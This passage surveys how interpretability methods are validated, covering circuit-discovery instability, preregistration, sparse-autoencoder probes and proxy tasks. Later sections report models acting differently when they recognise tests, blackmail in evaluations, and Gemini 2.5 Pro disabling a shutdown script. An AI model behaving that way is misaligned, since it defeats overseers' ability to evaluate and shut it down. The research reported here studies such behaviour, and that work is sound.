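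An earlier study tested methods that swap in values from other inputs, but compared their results with the circuit that is correct when activations are set to zero, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the correct circuit for the ablation being tested, all three methods recovered it perfectly. So even researchers who know a network's program completely can't determine the correct circuit until they specify how they will ablate.

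The settings used to find a circuit can also change which circuit is found. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for circuits in a small Llama model using seven configurations of one family of methods. On a task that involved completing a sentence with a year later than the one given, two configurations found circuits of 28 and 10 connections, which disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, respectively. The circuits seem about equally good, but their reported overlap implies that they share only three connections.

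Changing only the sample of data also changed the circuits. Across several models and tasks, pairs of circuits from resampled datasets had an average overlap of 0.56 (the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either). Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. They note that some of the instability may come from limited data, so it doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct.

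### A multiverse of circuits

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a multiverse analysis of circuit discovery for name completion in GPT-2 Small. The EU AI Act motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit is useful as documentation only if a second competent analyst would produce a compatible one.

The choices, all taken from published implementations, were:

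- seven discovery objectives;
- 22 combinations of an ablation method and a type of altered input;
- two prompt variants;
- five random samples of prompts;
- four metrics for evaluating the circuit;
- three thresholds for choosing its size.

These make 18,480 combinations. A software error crashed every run that used one of the discovery objectives, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so only 7,561 produced a result.

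A fixed program then turned each circuit into one of nine short claims about whether it lies mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed.

The disagreement rate, which Mahale calls the flip rate, is the probability that two randomly chosen combinations give different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)} .$$

$N$ is the number of combinations and $n_c$ is the number that give claim $c$. Suppose that, of 10 combinations, five give "early", three give "late" and two give "middle". Then $F = 1 - (20 + 6 + 2)/90 \approx 0.69$, even though half of the combinations give "early".

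For Mahale's circuits, $F$ was 73.2%, compared with about 89% if nine claims were equally common. The most common claim, with 41.1% of the combinations, was that the circuit is distributed and mainly in the early layers. The second most common, with 28.5%, was that it is sparse and mainly in the late layers.

Standardising any one choice helped only a little:

| Held fixed | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|
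| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also removed from the claim | 27.1% |

Circuit size matters most, but it is a result of the analysis, not a setting. It also makes the "early" and "late" claims seem more contradictory than they are. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same claim, which, judging by the counts, is almost certainly the early, distributed one. If so, they make up 87% of the circuits that led to that claim. A circuit of 10,000 connections contains 31% of the model's connections. Random circuits this large also all lead to a single claim because they touch every component, so the claim probably reflects the circuit's size more than the location of the behaviour.

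The 27% figure understates the disagreement among smaller circuits, because it includes millions of pairs of very large circuits that never disagree. At each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, the rate was between 34% and 58%.

Discarding combinations also affects the results. Comprehensiveness lost almost none of its combinations, while another metric lost 78%. Comprehensiveness therefore makes up 52% of the remaining pool instead of the planned 25%.

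Mahale also chose how to turn circuits into claims. The rate stayed between 70% and 77% when the boundaries between the size classes changed, so those boundaries do not explain the result. A different kind of claim, such as one about what the circuit's attention heads do, might have been more or less stable. The study covers one small model and one task, so nobody knows whether the figures would be similar for larger models.

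### Different circuits that do the same thing

Disagreement about a circuit's location may not matter if the different circuits carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. The researchers extracted 75 circuits using common tokens, rare tokens and mixtures of the two.

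The circuits looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The researchers also swapped internal activations between rare and common tokens and found them interchangeable.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that the rules used different components, and found that the tests distinguished them. The tests could still miss differences smaller than one to three percentage points, or differences within a single component.

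Mahale tested this explanation by checking whether pairs of circuits answered the same prompts correctly. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but much of that agreement could be chance. Two circuits that are each right on 70% of prompts would agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ even if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} ,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, 60% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.05. Identical answers would give 1. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and concludes that they are not interchangeable.

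That conclusion is right for the whole pool, but it is weaker evidence about circuits that work. The smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts. If "right" means preferring the correct name to the other name, they did no better than chance, and two circuits with random outputs will have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism the model uses. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, so their low kappa means only that their few errors fell on different prompts.

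The two studies are compatible because circuits that do a task well may share a mechanism, even though many defensible settings produce circuits that do it badly. Applying the swap tests from the Pythia study to Mahale's most accurate circuits would show whether those circuits share a mechanism.

### Options that are not equally good

A multiverse analysis treats every option as equally reasonable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that this can hide a real result among badly justified alternatives. If an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time, only one of the 32 combinations (3%) is the right analysis. They recommend including alternatives only when there is good reason to consider them equivalent, and treating the analysis as exploratory when it is unclear whether they are equivalent.

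This criticism applies to Mahale's study. Miller and colleagues explain that zeroing activations tests for a circuit that includes the mechanism for deciding to output a name at all, while replacing them with averages tests only for the choice between names. The metrics also differ, since sufficiency measures whether the circuit can do the task alone and comprehensiveness measures whether the model fails without it. Two analysts who use different metrics may therefore reach different conclusions and both be right.

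But the criticism explains only part of the disagreement, since 59.4% remained after Mahale fixed the metric. Whether the options are equivalent in theory also hardly matters for an audit, because two auditors can still file contradictory reports if published tools offer all the options and no standard specifies which to use.

### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and decision rules before collecting the data. It stops researchers from choosing an analysis because of its result, or from presenting an unexpected result as a prediction. They can still explore the data, but they have to label what they find that way as exploratory.

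Psychology adopted preregistration after many of its findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a large project in which 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as we would expect if preregistration reduces selective reporting. However, researchers who preregister may also choose different questions.

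A preregistered plan would also make interpretability researchers specify what would count against their claim. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuition and appealing pictures, and that researchers too rarely stated what result would show a hypothesis was wrong. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration. It reports that preregistration can make projects slower and more stressful, but researchers generally recommend it anyway.

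Preregistration is easier to get around in interpretability than in psychology. A psychologist usually registers a plan before collecting any data, whereas anyone can download GPT-2, try many analyses in private and then register the one that worked. Vaccaro raises a similar concern about behavioural experiments on AI models, where another run may cost only cents. In a simulation with 2,430 combinations of settings, the effect of an irrelevant number on the models' estimates ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Vaccaro therefore proposes a template in which researchers disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried.

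Steegen et al. point out that a preregistered result still comes from one combination of analysis choices, and the others remain hidden. Two equally careful teams could have preregistered different combinations from Mahale's study and, in good faith, reported "early layers" and "late layers" respectively. Preregistering a whole multiverse, as Mahale did, avoids this problem for the choices it includes.

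### A planned comparison that reversed

Mahale fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the main run, wrote an abstract for each possible outcome, and kept a dated log of changes to the plan. Mahale disclosed having looked at a small trial run first.

One hypothesis was that the disagreement rate among discovered circuits would be indistinguishable from the rate among random circuits of the same sizes. Instead, the rate was 73.2% for discovered circuits and 67.7% for random ones, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. Without a preregistered plan, it would have been easy to leave out the failed prediction or to present the difference as a discovery that circuit methods are less consistent than chance.

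That second reading would have been wrong, as the rates at particular sizes show:

| Connections per circuit | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 200 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 1,000 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs of the same size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| All pairs, whatever their size | 73.2% | 67.7% |

Random circuits with at least 1,000 connections all lead to the same claim, which lowers their overall rate. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the discovered circuits were more consistent on average than the random ones. They were still less consistent at sizes between 500 and 2,000 connections, but random circuits of those sizes agree mainly because their scattered connections touch nearly every component.

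A second planned result had a similar problem. Mahale predicted that the claims would differ by at least 10 percentage points more than the circuits' answers did. The overall gap was 33 points, but it was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes and negative at five of those.

Preregistration could not prevent these problems because the plan included the misleading comparisons, but it did let readers see what Mahale had predicted. Mahale reported the planned results alongside the breakdown by size, which is more useful than reporting either alone.

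### Sealed answers, hidden tests and replication

Other procedural safeguards deal with different risks:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Choosing the analysis or hypothesis after seeing the result | Flaws in the plan, and undisclosed trial runs |
| Multiverse analysis | Hiding how much the result depends on the listed choices | Choices that nobody listed, and options that are not equally good |
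| Sealed answers | Steering an investigation towards an answer the team knows | Whether success carries over to structure that nobody planted |
| Hidden test set | Fitting settings to particular test items | Biases that the hidden and public items share |
| Independent replication | Luck and mistakes specific to one team | Errors in methods or software that both teams use |

Sealing the answers, as in the blind auditing game, requires someone who knows them, so it works for planted behaviours but not for the unknown features of an ordinary model. Hidden test sets, like the one behind MIB's leaderboard, require a scoring rule that everyone accepts in advance. In Mahale's study, the metric was one of the disputed choices, so a hidden set of prompts would not have settled which one to use.

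Independent replication can reveal analysis choices that no list includes. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a project in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one brain-imaging dataset, and no two teams prepared the data in the same way. In another project, 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policies. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the choices that the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in the 73 teams' results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

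If interpretability is similar, Mahale's grid may understate how much real teams would disagree. Mahale also considers the measured rate a lower bound, because the software does not include every published ablation method. However, the grid gives unusual combinations the same weight as common ones, so real teams that follow the same conventions could agree more than the grid's combinations do.

AI agents could make such comparisons cheaper. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) proposes running many AI analysts on the same data and reporting the distribution of their answers. In one of its cases, the answers clustered around the original human estimate. But agents built on the same model may make the same questionable choices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate human teams.

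Chen combined two safeguards in a preregistered test of a mark-counting rule. The rule was frozen, so it could not be adjusted to fit the new latents, and the plan kept Chen from choosing a more favourable analysis afterwards. Mahale has preregistered, but not yet run, a similar check, which is a smaller version of the multiverse on Pythia-160M with criteria for a failed replication.

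## Judging methods by performance on practical tasks

Preregistration and replication can make a result more trustworthy, but they can't reveal a network's true features. Some researchers therefore set aside the question of true structure and ask whether a method performs a useful task better than simpler tools. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that they wanted to test SAEs on a task that people could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were ever going to serve ambitious purposes.

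Detecting harmful requests is one practical task that can test an interpretability method. People who know nothing about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can label the requests, and the labels don't depend on whether the network represents features as directions. Researchers can also compare an SAE with tools that make different assumptions or ignore the network's activations. Using such a task removes two kinds of circularity, because the test data no longer share the method's assumptions and the correct answers no longer come from earlier interpretability work.

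However, success on a practical task is weak evidence about the structure of activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82, where chance is 0.5. The latent fired mainly on punctuation. ChatGPT's texts in that dataset ended with a full stop more often than people's did, so the latent distinguished them without representing anything about authorship.

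A method can also find the real structure and still perform worse than a baseline on a practical task. Suppose an SAE has perfectly recovered 100 independent features with perpendicular directions, and the task is to predict the sum of their strengths. If the features vary equally, a probe restricted to 20 latents can explain at most 20% of the variance in that sum, while an ordinary linear probe on the activations can read the whole sum along a single direction.

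### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Probing seemed a promising use for SAEs. An ordinary probe has to learn a weight for each of an activation's thousands of entries, so it can easily fit chance patterns in a small or messy training set. If a few latents already represent the concept, a probe on those latents has to learn only a few weights.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification datasets with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they picked 16 or 128 latents by the same rule as SAEBench's sparse probing test and trained a logistic regression on them. They also applied five standard methods to the original activations: logistic regression, regression on the directions with the most variance, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

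With so many datasets and SAEs, some SAE probe will beat the standard methods somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared a toolkit of only the five standard methods with one that also included SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation AUC from each toolkit and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Practitioners also have to choose a method without knowing how it will perform on unseen data.

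Under this rule, adding a tool can lower performance. Suppose an ordinary probe has a true AUC of 0.90 and an SAE probe has 0.88, but on a small validation set the ordinary probe happens to score 0.89 and the SAE probe 0.91. Adding the SAE probe to the toolkit then lowers the true AUC of the selected probe by 0.02. Something like this seems to have happened in practice. With plenty of balanced data, the rule selected an SAE probe from the larger toolkit on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the larger toolkit's average test AUC was slightly lower than the smaller toolkit's.

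SAEs should have had more of an advantage in difficult conditions, so the team tested four:

| Condition | What changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkits with and without SAEs |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Toolkits with and without SAEs |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
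| Shifted inputs | Eight datasets with altered test texts, such as translations | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data and was a poor guide to which method to pick, so the methods had to be compared directly. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions, and often did worse on shifted inputs.

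Kantamneni and colleagues used the layer where the ordinary methods worked best, which favoured those methods, but they also used average test scores to decide which SAEs to include, which should have helped the SAEs. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

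It is hard to draw conclusions about the structure of activations from performance on a task. For example, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. That makes it a poor detector of the concept across languages. But the model may well have a feature for the English phrase, in which case the latent is correct but the wrong one for this task.

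### Stronger baselines

An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Its SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, so they could use information from every token. For a fair comparison, the baseline probes used the highest value of each entry in the original activations. But individual entries rarely mean anything on their own, so this baseline was weak.

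Kantamneni and colleagues built a better one, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the probe learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and computes

$$\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}} .$$

The vector $q$ decides how much each token counts, and $v$ measures the concept there. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won depended heavily on the competition:

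| SAE probe uses | Ordinary probe uses | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever of the two did better in validation | Last token or learned attention, chosen the same way | 8.7% |

A comparison that stopped at the second row would have shown a ninefold improvement, but more than half of it disappeared once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

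The team nearly made this mistake itself. A latent that fires on ungrammatical text led the team to suspect that many labels were wrong in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. This looked like a success for SAEs until the team found that ordinary logistic regression picked out the same kind of mislabelled sentences.

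On the mislabelled sentences, the latent agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than the logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate over the whole corrected test set, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly. CoLA's errors also show that the reliability of a practical task's ground truth depends on how accurate its labels are.

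Researchers have since turned the 113 datasets into sae-probes, one of the SAEBench scores. This score ranks SAEs against one another, so a team can report progress without checking whether any of its SAEs beats an ordinary probe.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith and colleagues closely studied the task of detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations for harmful and harmless prompts, some of which included jailbreaks, wording designed to get around a model's refusals. They tested the probes on prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

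An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on the new prompts and did better than a probe on a few SAE latents. The researchers had expected the latent probe to ignore superficial patterns and do better. A probe on a single latent could not even fit the training data. A probe on around 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

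To see whether the SAEs had lost relevant information, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE reconstructions. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts and by 0.048 on the new ones. The probe had access to the entire reconstruction, so the drop can't come from a limit on how many latents it could use. The SAEs must have discarded or distorted something that mattered for generalisation.

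The comparison disadvantaged SAEs in two ways. First, the linear probe scored 0.999, so no other method could have beaten it by more than 0.001. Second, the linear probe benefited from what the researchers learned from the SAEs. While inspecting the SAE latents, they noticed one for question marks, which led them to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to rely on them, although the researchers think they could have found these differences in other ways.

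The team then gave less priority to basic SAE research and moved towards comparing models before and after training, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. Its reasons included AxBench's steering results and failed attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models. It still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour. It advised those still working on SAEs to spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on the faults that make SAEs fail at tasks.

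### What a loss to a baseline shows

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE might not have performed best. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few human-understandable concepts. If they don't, the result counts against this use of interpretability rather than against SAEs in particular.

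A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is the kind of concept people want to find, so a large gap is a bad sign whether the SAE missed the concept or the model never had it. That is a good reason not to use SAEs for this job but a weaker reason to think their latents are wrong, and Smith and colleagues themselves list an ill-defined concept among the possible explanations.

Marks proposed a different test, in which people read descriptions of latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. In one of Marks's studies, researchers removed the influence of gender from a classifier of professions by deleting the latents that looked related to gender. They did this without data in which gender and profession were uncorrelated, which most methods would require. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks concedes that this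 makes the original success less impressive, but still expects the approach to be useful where no such shortcut exists.

For choosing tasks, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* recommends using standard machine learning on problems that are easy to detect from a model's behaviour. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* adds that solving a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy one, is evidence that an insight is real. The solution is evidence only if it would have failed without the insight.

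Another participant in Marks's exchange with the team suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. This suits interpretability better than predicting human labels. If the model's concept of harm differs slightly from the labellers', a method that captures the model's concept perfectly will predict the labels less accurately but should predict refusals well.

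### Tests of control and later exceptions

The choice of task can reintroduce shared assumptions. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs, probes and two versions of the logit lens by using each to make a model mention a topic. The study used 210 open-ended prompts and measured whether the topic appeared and whether the text stayed coherent. The lens methods generally did best among the interpretability methods, but interventions often made the text less coherent, and simple prompting worked better.

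All ten topics were words or short phrases, such as "coffee", "chess" and "San Francisco". The logit lens has a ready-made direction for "coffee", while an SAE needs a suitable latent with an accurate label. The ranking is useful for steering towards particular words, but might change for a concept like deception, which no single word captures. This problem affects the comparison with prompting less, since prompting doesn't rely on such directions.

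Later results for SAEs have been mixed. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAE probes were better at detecting personal information, although they did worse on English-only data. It also credits SAEs with discoveries nobody had specified in advance, such as latents that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or place. So far, ordinary probes usually do better when researchers know what they are looking for and have labels for it. Discovery is harder to score because a labeled task requires someone to have already named the answer.

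### Proxy tasks tied to a safety goal

*A Pragmatic Vision* proposes a research programme based on these lessons. The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstruction at a given sparsity, and says this taught it little about what SAEs could do. It now recommends starting from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) safe. Since the goal usually concerns future models, researchers choose a proxy task they can measure on current ones. A proxy task is suitable if success would make them more confident that they had moved towards the goal.

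The main example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The North Star, or ultimate goal, is to stop models from behaving differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress the effect in a current model. The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

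However, nobody knows the correct rate. Google DeepMind notes that the vector might also contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting the vector could cause bad behaviour rather than reveal it. The team doubts this happened but considers it important to check.

Trying simple methods first is also part of the programme. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and traced this behaviour to confusion over conflicting instructions. After they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Studying its activations would have been slower and might have added nothing.

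Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as control. A researcher who thinks one direction causes refusals can predict that removing it will make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and then check. The prediction should be about something outside interpretability, such as the model's replies, because a claim that a latent is "causally meaningful" can be true by the standards of the method that produced the latent.

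Some researchers think judging methods by practical tasks gives up too much. Leo Gao argues in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* that a full understanding of mechanisms is most valuable when competing hypotheses are hard to tell apart. Two models might behave identically on every available task for different reasons, and only one of them might be safe later. Google DeepMind doesn't want work on full understanding to stop, but thinks it should also have to show results on tasks.

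### Noticing when a proxy has failed

Google DeepMind acknowledges that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law. Its example is a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions and miss every strategic lie. The team recommends that researchers regularly try to break their own proxies, ask what a metric would miss, test on different kinds of data, and change any task that stops tracking the goal.

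Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the programme but calls this drift its "Achilles' heel". Amer argues that advising researchers to attack their own proxies is sensible, but that this is a norm of good practice and not a method for detecting when progress on a task no longer means progress toward its goal. A team could spend months improving the wrong thing before it noticed.

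The criticism is fair, although no complete solution seems possible. A team can measure the score $M$ but not the goal $G$, because the models that matter do not exist yet. It can add a second task with different weaknesses and check whether improvements on one task also appear on the other. That would expose a detector that relies on explicit admissions, if the second task contains lies without them. It would miss any weakness that the two tasks share.

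The work on Sonnet 4.5 shows how quickly a proxy can stop tracking what it is meant to measure. According to Google DeepMind, several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not change how often it resorted to blackmail. A team that scored vectors only by how rarely the model mentioned tests would have rated these complete successes. Scoring them by how much bad behaviour they uncovered would be worse, because it would favour vectors that cause bad behaviour. Lindsey's team prefers to explore freely and use objective tasks mainly as a final check, which limits how far it can optimise for a misleading score.

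### Whether to benchmark at all

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic go further in defending free exploration in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argue that mature sciences can rely on single numbers because researchers already know which hypotheses they are comparing. A nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy could have measured carefully and still missed the answer, because nobody had thought of nuclear reactions. Interpretability may be at a similar stage, since even the idea of a feature is in dispute.

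Olah and Jermyn describe papers that define a metric, assume that it tracks the property of interest, and then measure it very carefully. If the assumption is wrong, the result can be precise but irrelevant. Anthropic made a version of this mistake with a new penalty for training SAEs. The summary scores looked promising, and researchers realized they were misleading only after inspecting the features.

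Olah and Jermyn's alternative is to look for patterns too complex to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. The first cells seen under a microscope, for example, were convincing without a significance test. But the pattern must also come from the thing being studied. They warn that much of the structure in saliency maps comes from the original image. SAEs trained on random networks show the same danger. Olah and Jermyn accept that qualitative research makes it very easy to fool oneself, and they don't oppose measurement where researchers understand what they are measuring.

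AxBench co-author Christopher Potts sympathises with them but thinks that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in a field without benchmarks. Attention then follows fashion and influence, he argues, so work from a famous laboratory gets noticed whatever its results, while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. With a benchmark, an unknown team with an unpopular idea can get attention by scoring well. As evidence, Potts says that the field quickly converged on SAEs before they had a record of success, and that most negative results had little influence until prominent SAE researchers voiced doubts themselves.

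Potts also worries that benchmarks encourage people to refine old ideas, but says they are cheap to replace. The AxBench team built its benchmark in a few months on a small budget, and a company like Anthropic could afford a new version every week. Frequent replacement would make it hard to overfit to one set of questions. It would help less with faults that successive versions share, and cheap benchmarks tend to have faults in common. AxBench kept its costs down partly by using automatic descriptions and a language model as judge, and these two parts later caused the most difficulty.

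Furman, another researcher in the debate, argues that benchmarks let researchers in the rest of machine learning move fast and still make progress. A score tied to ground truth eliminates bad ideas even when researchers use weak statistics or have mistaken theories about why their methods work. Interpretability has no equivalent score for whether someone has understood a network, so the same habits are not safe there. Furman's example is a study that applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor whose workings were completely known. The methods produced plausible findings but missed how the chip processes information.

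On this view, interpretability needs stricter methods than ordinary machine learning. Before publishing, researchers should identify how they might be fooling themselves and run a test that would reveal it. One of InterpBench's creators replied that networks with known mechanisms could provide the missing check if they were realistic enough. Furman agreed that such networks are worth building, but did not agree that researchers could safely try to raise their scores on them as they would on an ordinary benchmark.
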